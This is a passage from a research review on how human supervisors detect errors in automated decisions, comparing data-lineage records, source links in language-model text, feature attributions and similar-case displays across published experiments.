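With a lineage record, she can filter for claims whose income came from the failed import. This returns all 300 affected claims and none where the income really was zero. Searching for zero incomes instead would return 2,300 claims, 87% of them with correct incomes.

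A wrong input doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, since some of the 300 may earn so little that they would get the same payment anyway. If 240 of the 300 decisions are wrong, the chance of error in this group is 80%. That is far above the 9% threshold that applies when a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless intervention, so she should hold all 300. The failure gives her no reason to hold the other 9,700 unless it may have affected other data too. Until the data team rules that out, she can justify holding the whole batch, because a few hours' delay probably does less harm than reclaiming money people have already spent.

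All this assumes that the software recorded the failure. If the feed delivered zeros and reported success, each record would look normal on its own. She might not notice that the number of zeros in the whole batch had risen from about 2,000 to 2,300, but if she grouped the claims by source, a feed in which every income is zero would stand out.

Somebody also has to think to run the filter. When a failure is this obvious, the office could set the software to hold every claim with a failed import rather than rely on her to open a display. A human reader adds more when the record needs interpreting, as with the seasonal worker's old income figure.

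### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

False zeros have also affected a real system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to send a report of abuse or neglect for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home and how likely someone is to report the child again, and the tool displays the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still decline to send the report with a supervisor's approval.

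The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score that each call should have had and compared it with the one on the worker's screen. Most were the same or close. Other mismatches arose because information about the adults in a case changed over time, but these probably mattered less. The analysis covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.

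The workers did use the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, but they chose different calls. Among calls whose correct score fell in the mandatory range, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%.

They didn't follow the tool blindly, though. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the score was too low, and around 30% otherwise. When the correct score made investigation mandatory, they were about as likely to send the call for investigation whatever score they saw, even if the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Later events support their judgement. In the same 11-to-15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others.

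Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined 34% of all calls the tool labelled mandatory and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. If overruling a false label counts as a correct intervention and overruling a correct label counts as a needless one, then H is 0.43, F is at most 0.34, and d' is at least 0.24. d' would be much higher only if false labels were very common. This scoring is a little harsh, because the county didn't expect workers to follow the tool every time, and a worker could have good reasons to decline a call with a correct label.

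The workers had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which holds hundreds of data elements and still contained the correct child-welfare history. They had time to do so, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed no reasons and none of its input values. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have helped workers find the fault, but might also have led them to trust the summary and stop looking at the original records. No worker saw such a display, so the study didn't test either possibility.

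The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues supports giving supervisors access to the underlying data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that access, because the researchers analysed past decisions and couldn't vary what the workers saw. The workers may also never have noticed that any score was wrong. When a score was too low, the family's true records were more worrying than it implied, so a worker who gave the score little weight and relied on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. Every case also came with a phone call, whereas someone watching an automated hotline would have to decide which cases to open before she could notice that a record and a score didn't match.

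### Explanations of the training data

Researchers have tested explanations of training data more directly, but mostly by asking people for their impressions. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, turned the kind of documentation specialists write for datasets into questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers covered how the developers collected the data, whom it represented, its recommended uses, its known problems and general facts about it.

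After refining the design through 17 interviews, they tested it on 27 people, from beginners to people with machine learning experience. Each person read about four imaginary systems. The explanations revealed obvious problems in the data, such as small samples and unbalanced demographics, for a system that recommended bail decisions and one that recognised facial expressions. The data looked fairly balanced for a university admissions system and one that identified speakers.

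The participants trusted the systems with balanced data more and rated them as fairer. The median trust rating was 31 for those systems and 26.5 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. The median fairness ratings were 22.5 and 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. Expertise made no significant difference. In interviews, 21 of the 27 said that the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. Five said that the mere presence of an explanation made them trust the systems more, which is worrying if the explanation describes bad data.

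These results suggest that people without technical training can understand a description of training data and respond to what it contains. But only the bail and facial-expression systems had flawed data, so some of the difference may reflect distrust of those uses. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and Anik and Bunt acknowledge the lack of behavioural data as a key limitation. Participants had no outputs to accept or overrule, so the study provides no evidence about gates or switches.

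Two later experiments come a little closer to error detection. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2024) had 39 people critique an automated hiring system after reading about its training data, either as a story or as questions and answers. The format could affect how accurate the critiques were. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, a study with 32 participants, Anik and Bunt (2026) found that detailed explanations raised perceived trust, fairness and understanding but took more mental effort. Revealing the detail gradually did little to reduce this. The extra effort may not matter much for a supervisor, who can read about the training data once, before she starts, but she can't use a critique of the whole system to identify which applicant it has wrongly rejected.

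Knowledge of the training data is perhaps more useful to someone who can change the system. In *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts adjusted a prediction model's training data using explanations of the data, the model, or both. Those with both made manual changes faster and in fewer steps, and explanations of the model alone were not enough to guide improvements. Their task resembles that of an asynchronous supervisor, who changes how the system will behave later. The users also reported more trust in the predictions, but that alone doesn't show that they would overrule predictions when they should.

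Training data attribution, a finer-grained technique, traces an output to the training examples that influenced it. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) presents early research into what users would want to use it for.

### The missing test of lineage displays

In recent computing research, no controlled experiment appears to have tested whether showing supervisors where a decision's input data came from improves their interventions. Older work on quality labels for business data might have come closer to testing this.

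In the closest recent test, Law and colleagues ran two online experiments with 90 people each. Participants rated the accuracy of a chatbot's claims about website data. Some saw only the claims, others could also see the code, and others could hover over a figure to see the analysis steps and intermediate results. In the first experiment, all the claims were correct, and people who could see the steps tended to rate them as more accurate than people without explanations did. In the second, the researchers planted errors in some claims, and people who could see the steps rated the wrong claims as less accurate than either of the other groups did.

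Together, the two results are encouraging because they suggest that people got better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, and didn't just become more trusting or more suspicious. But the higher ratings for correct claims come from an experiment without any errors, where people may have judged differently. Measuring d' would require both rates from the same people under the same conditions. Participants also had nothing to stop and faced no penalty for mistakes. The experiments presented every claim to them for review, so the results can't show whether someone watching a running system would have hovered over the right figure.

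A full lineage record may also be too much to read. In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo, Polat and colleagues (2025) observe that provenance is often too detailed and not adapted to the person using it. Their prototype gives the record to a language model, which answers the user's questions. That makes the record easier to use, but the supervisor depends on the language model to report it correctly. Kalo and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users, and another language model graded the conversations on a five-point scale. For the simulated domain expert, the answers averaged 4.8 for correctness but only 3.4 for depth. They argue that testing with real people isn't feasible for so many kinds of user and task, so we don't know how well a real benefits officer would do with it.

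Advocates of lineage often take its value for granted. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which promotes standard "system cards" for AI, calls data provenance critical for reducing risk and maintaining confidence in AI outputs. Vendors make a similar claim when they promise that lineage will support human supervisors. The claim is plausible, but a buyer should ask how many planted data errors supervisors caught with and without the lineage display.

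## Checking generated text against its sources

Software can log where an income figure came from because the figure has its own field. Text from a language model is harder to trace. When a model summarises a patient's file, it writes new sentences, and nothing automatically connects each one to a particular line of the file, so developers add source links. As with lineage records, a supervisor can use these links without knowing the model. But links that look identical can mean different things, depending on how the software made them.

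### Four kinds of link

The most familiar aid for checking generated text is the numbered citation in a chatbot's answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. The cited passage could have shaped the answer, but the citation doesn't show that it did, because the model may have relied on its training instead. Other systems search for sources only after the model has written its answer. In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), software sent ChatGPT's finished answer to a search engine and displayed the top results as citations. Those results played no part in writing the answer, though they may support it.

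A model can also link a finished text to its source in much finer detail. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise a medical note, split the summary into claims, and match each claim to a passage in the note. When a reader hovers over a phrase in the summary, the matching passage lights up. These links, too, show only possible support, and the researchers note that they need not reflect how the model wrote the summary. Medical experts reviewed 159 links from 10 notes and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. One slightly-off link connected "sore throat and cough" to "rhinopharyngitis", an illness that often but not always involves both. The wrong links came largely from hallucinations, which are statements that the source contradicts or doesn't contain.

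A third method copies values directly from a table. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a model describes a basketball game from its statistics. Where the text needs a number such as "30", the model writes the name of the field that holds it, and ordinary software inserts the value. Here the link does show what produced the number, but it doesn't cover the words around it, so a sentence can present a player's minutes as his points and still carry a working link. In a check of 20 test cases, more than 99% of the references pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the table for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because the same number often appears in several places.

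The fourth method tests whether the passages are enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, describe journalists who ask a model which officers used force in a 35-page police file. Let L(T, Q) be the model's answer to question Q from the full text T. The software looks for a small selection of sentences, P, such that L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). In one version, it works as follows:

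1. Split the file into 20 blocks and rank them by how relevant they are to the question and the answer.
2. Give the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until it produces the same answer as before.
3. Remove sentences from those blocks as long as the answer stays the same.

The selection is minimal when removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer. On five collections of documents, the recommended version returned 3% to 11% of the text on average and cost only slightly more than asking the original question.

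Lin and colleagues also applied this test to simpler ways of linking an answer to its sources. Passages retrieved by a search, which made up a tenth of the text, reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection. When they asked a model to name the sentences behind an answer, those sentences reproduced it in 37% to 79% of cases. A supervisor therefore can't rely on a model's own list of sources as a record of what it used.

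A selection that passes shows only that those sentences are sufficient to produce the answer. If the police file names the officer in three places, each of them might pass, and the model may have relied on any or all of them. The test also works badly for averages and some other calculations. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a sentence containing only the number 3 could pass. If the model's answer is wrong, the selection reproduces the wrong answer, but it can still be useful to a person who reads it. If the model says that an officer used force and the selected sentence lists him only as the reporting officer, she can see that the answer goes beyond the evidence.

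### Checking a summary claim by claim

Suppose a hospital's system writes discharge summaries and sends them to family doctors at six in the evening unless the ward doctor holds them. One summary makes 20 claims, each with a link. Two of the claims are unsupported, and the summary leaves out the patient's allergy to penicillin. The ward doctor opens each link and goes through these questions:

1. Does the source exist? The summary reports that a second scan showed no change. The link opens the report of the first scan, and the file contains no second one.
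2. Does it support the claim? According to the summary, the patient stopped taking warfarin in May. The linked note records only that a doctor considered stopping it.
3. Is it current? The kidney result matches a laboratory report from this morning. A report from March could have matched the summary just as well, so she has to look at the date and check for anything newer.
4. Is anything missing? No link leads to the allergy, because no claim mentions it.

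Checking the links at 20 seconds each takes her 6 minutes and 40 seconds. In that time she can find both unsupported claims, but she won't find the missing allergy, however carefully she checks. She will find that only if she reads the file, remembers the patient or has a list of what every discharge summary must contain.

Checking a link may also take longer than twenty seconds. When Kambhamettu and colleagues asked medical experts to validate summaries of about 150 words against notes of about 300, each pair took 10 to 25 minutes, including the time to propose corrections. With about 16 links to a summary, that is roughly 40 to 95 seconds a link. It would make sense for her to read a note this short in full first, since that takes only a minute or two and would reveal the allergy, but she can't read a 35-page file for every summary.

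Traceable Text could help readers find omissions. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that is linked to the summary. The ward doctor could then skim the unhighlighted text, which is where the allergy would be. The researchers didn't test whether readers find omissions this way, though two participants noticed source passages that they wanted to understand and that the summary didn't cover.

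A failed check doesn't prove the claim is wrong. The link may point to the wrong passage, or to only one of two passages that together support the claim. A supervisor who deletes every claim with a bad link will therefore sometimes intervene needlessly. She should search the file for other support before she changes anything, which makes verification take longer.

### Faster checking and better checking

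The most encouraging result for source links comes from the experiment on Traceable Text. Twenty people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, answered questions about medical notes and their summaries, with links half of the time. Four of each person's eight questions were about summaries containing real GPT-4 hallucinations. On those, participants answered correctly 70% of the time with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). On summaries that experts had validated, they answered correctly 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

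Links also saved time, cutting the average across all the questions from 2.5 minutes to 1.4. Participants' confidence didn't differ significantly with and without links, even though they were mostly right about the hallucinations with links and nearly always wrong without them.

The jump from 12.5% to 70% probably overstates what a supervisor would gain. The researchers wrote questions that participants could answer only by noticing and resolving a disagreement between the summary and the note, so each question directed them to where something was wrong. The participants were also mostly patients reading medical jargon, and a doctor would presumably do better than 12.5% without any links. The experiment also doesn't measure how often people intervene needlessly, because the researchers told participants beforehand that the validated summaries were sound.

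Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether summaries of basketball games matched a table of statistics. In the faulty summaries, the researchers had swapped one reference to the table for another whose value differed by no more than 2. Each person checked four summaries, two with links to the table and two without, and earned a reward for right answers. With links, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to identify errors.

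Saving a fifth of the time is worthwhile, since a supervisor could check a quarter more summaries in the same hours. But it is surprising that accuracy didn't improve, because hovering over a wrong number would have shown that it came from the wrong field. One explanation that fits both experiments is that links are better at helping people resolve doubts they already have than at prompting new ones. People answering the medical questions already had something specific to check, while the basketball readers had to find one wrong number among many that all had the same kind of link. But the materials also differed in other ways. For example, a lay person can search a table of statistics more easily than a doctor's note.

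Lin and colleagues tested their minimal selections with eight people. Each considered questions about police reports, legal documents, scientific papers and financial documents, with a minimal selection, passages from an ordinary search, or no passages. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the minimal selections an average usefulness rating of 4.75, compared with 3.1 for the search results. They judged that the minimal selection contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search results. Without useful passages, they often resorted to keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches to find the relevant text.

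These ratings measure perceived usefulness. The study doesn't report whether participants recognised wrong answers, so it can't show whether the selections helped them do so. Lin and colleagues also calculate that the "human review effort" for their method is 3% to 12% of the document. This figure doesn't show better detection either, because it assumes that a person reads only the selection whenever the selection reproduces the model's answer, and a selection can reproduce a wrong answer.

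### Sources compared with explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), and some included three clickable sources. Each person saw every combination of right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources, once.

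The first two rows below come from the results of Kim and colleagues, and the formulas for d' and c give the other two.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers that people rejected (H) | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Right answers that people rejected (F) | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.79 |

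Explanations mainly made people more reluctant to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources barely changed that reluctance but helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This ability, measured by d', was very low to begin with because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people get wrong. The wrong answers therefore tended to look more plausible than the right ones, which is why d' is negative without sources. People caught the most errors when they saw sources without explanations, but even then they let more than two-thirds of the wrong answers stand.

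When people saw an explanation as well as the sources, they caught 23.1% of wrong answers, down from 31.8% with sources alone, but they also rejected fewer correct answers. If these rates carried over to a system that is wrong 10% of the time, showing sources alone would be better once a missed error was about seven times as harmful as a needless intervention.

In this experiment, Kim and colleagues generated the answers with ChatGPT and attached links from another system, Perplexity AI, so the answers were not based on the linked sources. People could still use the links to check an answer, since the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. We can learn little from the result about systems whose links are broken or irrelevant.

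When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong one the other 63%. People who had sources but didn't open any were right 24.2% of the time. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. Some of the difference between the groups may reflect the kind of person who opens sources, because Kim and colleagues couldn't assign people at random to click.

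Contradictions within an explanation also helped people spot wrong answers. One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so those three questions may have been easier for some other reason. None of the explanations for right answers contained one, so the study couldn't measure how many right answers people would reject because of a slip in the supporting detail.

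### Trust in links that nobody opens

A link can affect a supervisor even if she never opens it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was no smaller when the links were invalid, broken or hallucinated.

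Ding and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. People again trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Some participants saw random citations, which the software had taken from other people's questions. Unlike the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment, these raised trust less than valid citations did, though they still raised it. Perhaps people recognized some of the random citations because the web address was about an unrelated subject, while Li and Aral's invalid links looked more convincing. Some extra trust in an answer with good sources is reasonable, but it is not reasonable for broken links to raise trust just as much. Neither experiment measured whether people rejected wrong answers.

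Most people don't check the sources cited in generated text. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Checking might have lowered their trust, or they might have checked because they were already suspicious. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that people seldom used the references in several chatbots. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, where people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction remained high, even with a system whose references were less accurate. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

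If the ward doctor opened only two of her 20 links, chosen at random, she would have a 19% chance of checking at least one of the two unsupported claims. A test might not reveal this habit if she knew someone was watching. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they thought aloud. The rate of opening sources was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

All of these experiments showed a person each text and asked for a response, so the task was more like reviewing every output than deciding when to intervene. The ward doctor would also have to choose which summaries to open. If the hospital sends 200 summaries a day with 20 links each, checking every link at 20 seconds would take about 22 hours. Even a conscientious doctor would leave most of the links unopened. She can't find errors through links she doesn't open, but those links may still make her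 more confident in the summary.

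## Judging feature attributions and similar cases

The ward doctor can check a discharge summary against the patient's file. But many systems produce only a score or a label, such as the risk that a benefit claim is fraudulent, and no document contains the right answer. A supervisor can still ask whether the score or label has a sensible basis, and developers offer feature attributions and similar past cases to help her answer.

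### How an attribution divides up a score

Suppose the benefits office has a system that scores each claim for fraud from 0 to 100. It suspends payment at 50 or above unless a supervisor overrides it. One man's claim scores 56, and the screen breaks the score down:

| | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Base score (the average over past claims) | 20 |
| Income changed sharply since last month | +18 |
| New bank account | +15 |
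| Three jobs in the past year | +12 |
| Ten years at the same address | −9 |
| Score | 56 |

If the model is a weighted sum, each line of the table comes from a simple formula:

contribution = weight × (claimant's value − average value)

Suppose each job in the past year adds 6 points and the average claimant had one job. This man had three, so his job history adds 6 × (3 − 1) = 12 points more than the average claimant's. The supervisor knows that the man picks fruit in summer and packs parcels in winter, so three jobs a year is normal for him. Without those 12 points he would score 44, and the office would pay him.

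In most current models, though, the effect of one input depends on the others. SHAP, a common method borrowed from game theory, deals with this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one makes. Suppose either a new bank account or a run of three jobs alone raises the score from 20 to 25, but the two together raise it to 50. The bank account adds 5 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 15, and the job history also gets 15. The contributions still add up to the score, since 20 + 15 + 15 = 50. But if the supervisor dismisses the job history and subtracts its 15 points, she gets 35, when the model would have given 25 without it. The display doesn't show that the two inputs mattered mainly in combination.

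LIME, another widely used method, makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights approximate the model's behaviour only near that case.

### How software finds similar cases

To find similar cases, software turns each case into a list of numbers, coding categories such as occupation as 0 or 1, and calculates how far apart the lists are. The usual distance between cases x and y is

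distance = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …]

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) used this distance to find the two closest cases in a model's training data. Their display showed the model's prediction and the true answer for each, so people could see whether the model had been right about similar cases.

The units used to measure income can change which past cases the software counts as closest. Suppose the fruit picker earned €18,000 from three jobs. One past claimant earned €18,100 from one job, and another earned €18,400 from three. If the software measures income in euros, their distances are about 100 and 400, so it picks the claimant with one job. If it measures income in thousands of euros, the distances are about 2.0 and 0.4, so it picks the one with three jobs. The supervisor probably won't know which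 units the developers chose, but she can often tell that someone with one steady job is a poor match for a seasonal worker.

### What a supervisor can infer

An attribution describes the model, so the supervisor can use it to find an error only by comparing it with what she knows about the work. An implausible factor, such as the fruit picker's three jobs, suggests that the model has misinterpreted the case. A missing factor may be even more useful. If his employer always pays January's wages in February, that explains the sharp change in income, and if the list omits this, the model probably didn't take it into account. A poor match among the similar cases suggests that the model was trained on few people like him, but it isn't evidence of whether he is honest.

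None of these inferences is reliable. A new bank account and a sudden change in income are plausible signs of fraud, but we would also expect them after a divorce. A supervisor can just as easily make the reverse mistake and reject a correct score because the reason for it is absurd. The haemorrhage tool reacts to the scanner's mark, but its score may still be right.

An odd factor can be worth acting on even if most outputs that have one are right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the supervisor notices an odd factor in 40% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. She will then notice odd factors in 40 wrong outputs and 180 right ones, so only 18% of these outputs are wrong. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless intervention, 18% is above the 9% threshold for intervening, and she should intervene on all of them. The other outputs are wrong 7.7% of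 the time, so she should let those stand. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should ignore odd factors.

The usefulness of attributions therefore depends on how much more often supervisors see something odd in wrong outputs than in right ones. Measuring that difference requires experiments.

### Early experiments with lay people

The best-known studies with negative results date from 2018 to 2021 and used models that are simple by current standards. They are still relevant because they tested how people respond to information about a model's inputs, and a better model doesn't obviously change that.

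*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum that added $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people could see the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high.

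In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its mistaken price than those who couldn't, even though the weight on bathrooms might have alerted them to the problem. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and people who could see the weights made the worst. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave much the same results.

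The later experiments suggest why. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who saw the weights got better at correcting its mistakes. When a note on the screen pointed out an apartment's unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights apparently had so much to read that they overlooked the layout. Someone monitoring a running system is in much the same position as the people in the first experiment, since she rarely makes her own estimate beforehand.

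In Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues' *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), 300 people predicted either whether defendants would reoffend or whether people had high incomes. The explanations were short rules that fixed the model's prediction whatever the other inputs were. Participants predicted income more accurately with the AI than without it, but adding explanations made no significant difference. Neither the AI nor the explanations significantly improved predictions of reoffending. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but explanations didn't improve that ability. Of the 200 participants who had help from the AI, 14 were more accurate than it was, and only four of the 14 had seen explanations.

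In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) designed a fairer test of whether explanations help people catch errors. They had noticed that in eight earlier studies the AI alone did better than people working with it, so people's best strategy was to always follow the AI. Their own experiments, with 1,626 people, used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were. In two tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted. The third task used law school admission questions and written reasons, a kind of explanation that needs separate treatment.

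Everyone who had the AI's help saw both its answer and its confidence. On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and unaided people 82%. People with only the answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding highlights did not improve accuracy. Highlights a researcher chose by hand worked no better than the automatic ones.

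Explanations of the AI's answers to the beer review and law school questions helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily judge most of the book reviews on their own and soon learned to distrust the AI. If so, a supervisor is least likely to be misled by a persuasive explanation when she could have caught the error without one.

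### Heat maps for factory workers and radiologists

The strongest positive result comes from people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and 113 radiologists in the United States. Each worker inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, and each radiologist inspected 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of the regions behind the score.

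The paper reports the rates and accuracies below, and the other figures come from the formulas for d' and c. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sound boards or healthy lungs that people judged correctly and the share of defective boards or diseased lungs that they judged correctly.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, heat map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, heat map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
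| Wrong outputs overruled (H) | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Right outputs overruled (F) | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| d' | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |

In the factory, workers caught more of the AI's errors and overruled fewer of its correct outputs with heat maps than with only the score. They took no longer, at about five seconds a board. Heat maps made them slightly more accurate than the AI alone, whereas they were less accurate than the AI when they had only the score.

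The rise in H is based on very few errors. The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards, missing two defects and raising three false alarms. Heat maps that happened to be especially clear on one or two of those boards could account for much of the rise. The fall in F is more reliable because it is based on the other 195 boards.

The radiologists improved in a different way. With heat maps, they overruled the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their d' rose only a little, while c more than doubled, so most of the change came from their becoming more reluctant to overrule the AI. The AI was again wrong on only five images, and the drop in H could be due to chance. If we take the rates at face value, radiologists with heat maps would miss about 7 more errors and make about 87 fewer needless interventions per 1,000 outputs from a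 system that is wrong 10% of the time. The heat maps would be worth having unless a missed error were more than about 13 times as harmful as a needless intervention. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone, so the heat maps don't seem to have made them miss more disease overall.

### Similar cases as a warning sign

Chen, Liao and colleagues directly compared attributions with similar cases. Their 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged whether people earned more than $50,000 or guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again while thinking aloud, this time with the AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. Half of the predictions came with LIME attributions and half with the two most similar training cases.

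Taking both tasks together, their published counts give the following:

| | Attributions | Similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 16 of 78 (21%) | 34 of 78 (44%) |
| The same people's correct answers to those questions when working alone | 31 of 78 (40%) | 38 of 78 (49%) |
| Wrong answers when the AI was right | 16 of 130 (12%) | 16 of 130 (12%) |

If we treat the first row as H and the last as F, d' was 0.34 with attributions and 1.00 with similar cases. With similar cases, people corrected more errors without spoiling more correct outputs, which is the pattern we want. But the middle row shows that they did no better on these questions with similar cases than they had done alone. They corrected 10 of the 40 answers they had first got wrong, but gave up 14 of the 38 they had got right. With attributions, they corrected only 3 of 47 and gave up 18 of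 31. They also found the questions in the similar-case half slightly easier. No group saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether the attributions made people's answers worse or the predictions alone would have done so.

Participants' comments as they thought aloud suggest what went wrong. Those who were unsure of their own judgement often looked for a flaw in the attribution, found none, and deferred to the AI. In the biography task, highlighted words distracted participants from the rest of the text. Four times, participants disagreed with the highlights but still accepted the AI's wrong answer. Six times, a participant who had first answered correctly, in agreement with the AI, switched to a wrong answer after seeing the attribution, mainly because something in it looked wrong. No participant made this kind of switch after seeing similar cases.

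Similar cases also gave a much clearer warning. The AI had been wrong about both neighbours in 23 of the 78 cases where its current prediction was wrong, and in none of the 130 where it was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the 55 where the AI was wrong but had been right about at least one neighbour.

Similar cases should carry more information than feature attributions. An attribution only rearranges what is already in the input and the model, while the true outcomes of past cases come from outside both. Guo, Ustun and Hullman proved that an explanation computed only from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker, but their proof doesn't apply to similar cases shown with their outcomes.

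Developers who want to copy this display should probably take the neighbours from cases kept out of training. Many models fit their training data so closely that they are almost never wrong about it, and the warning would hardly ever appear if the neighbours came from that data.

### Can attributions expose a biased model?

A supervisor may also want to know whether the model has a flaw that affects many outputs, such as a bias against women. An attribution that highlighted "she" or "her" in a job application might reveal this bias.

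In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), an AI read online biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and people could override it. Some saw explanations that highlighted words related to the job, and others saw highlighted words related to gender. ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights concerned gender, but these overrides were no more accurate. Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate than having no explanation.

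People evidently noticed the gender words and became suspicious. But knowing that a model uses gender isn't enough to identify its wrong predictions, because many of its predictions will still be right. The job-related highlights were more worrying, because people tended to assume that the AI was free of gender bias and accept its predictions, including stereotypical errors such as calling a female professor a teacher. An organisation that wanted to hide a biased model could choose an explanation method that highlights job-related words.

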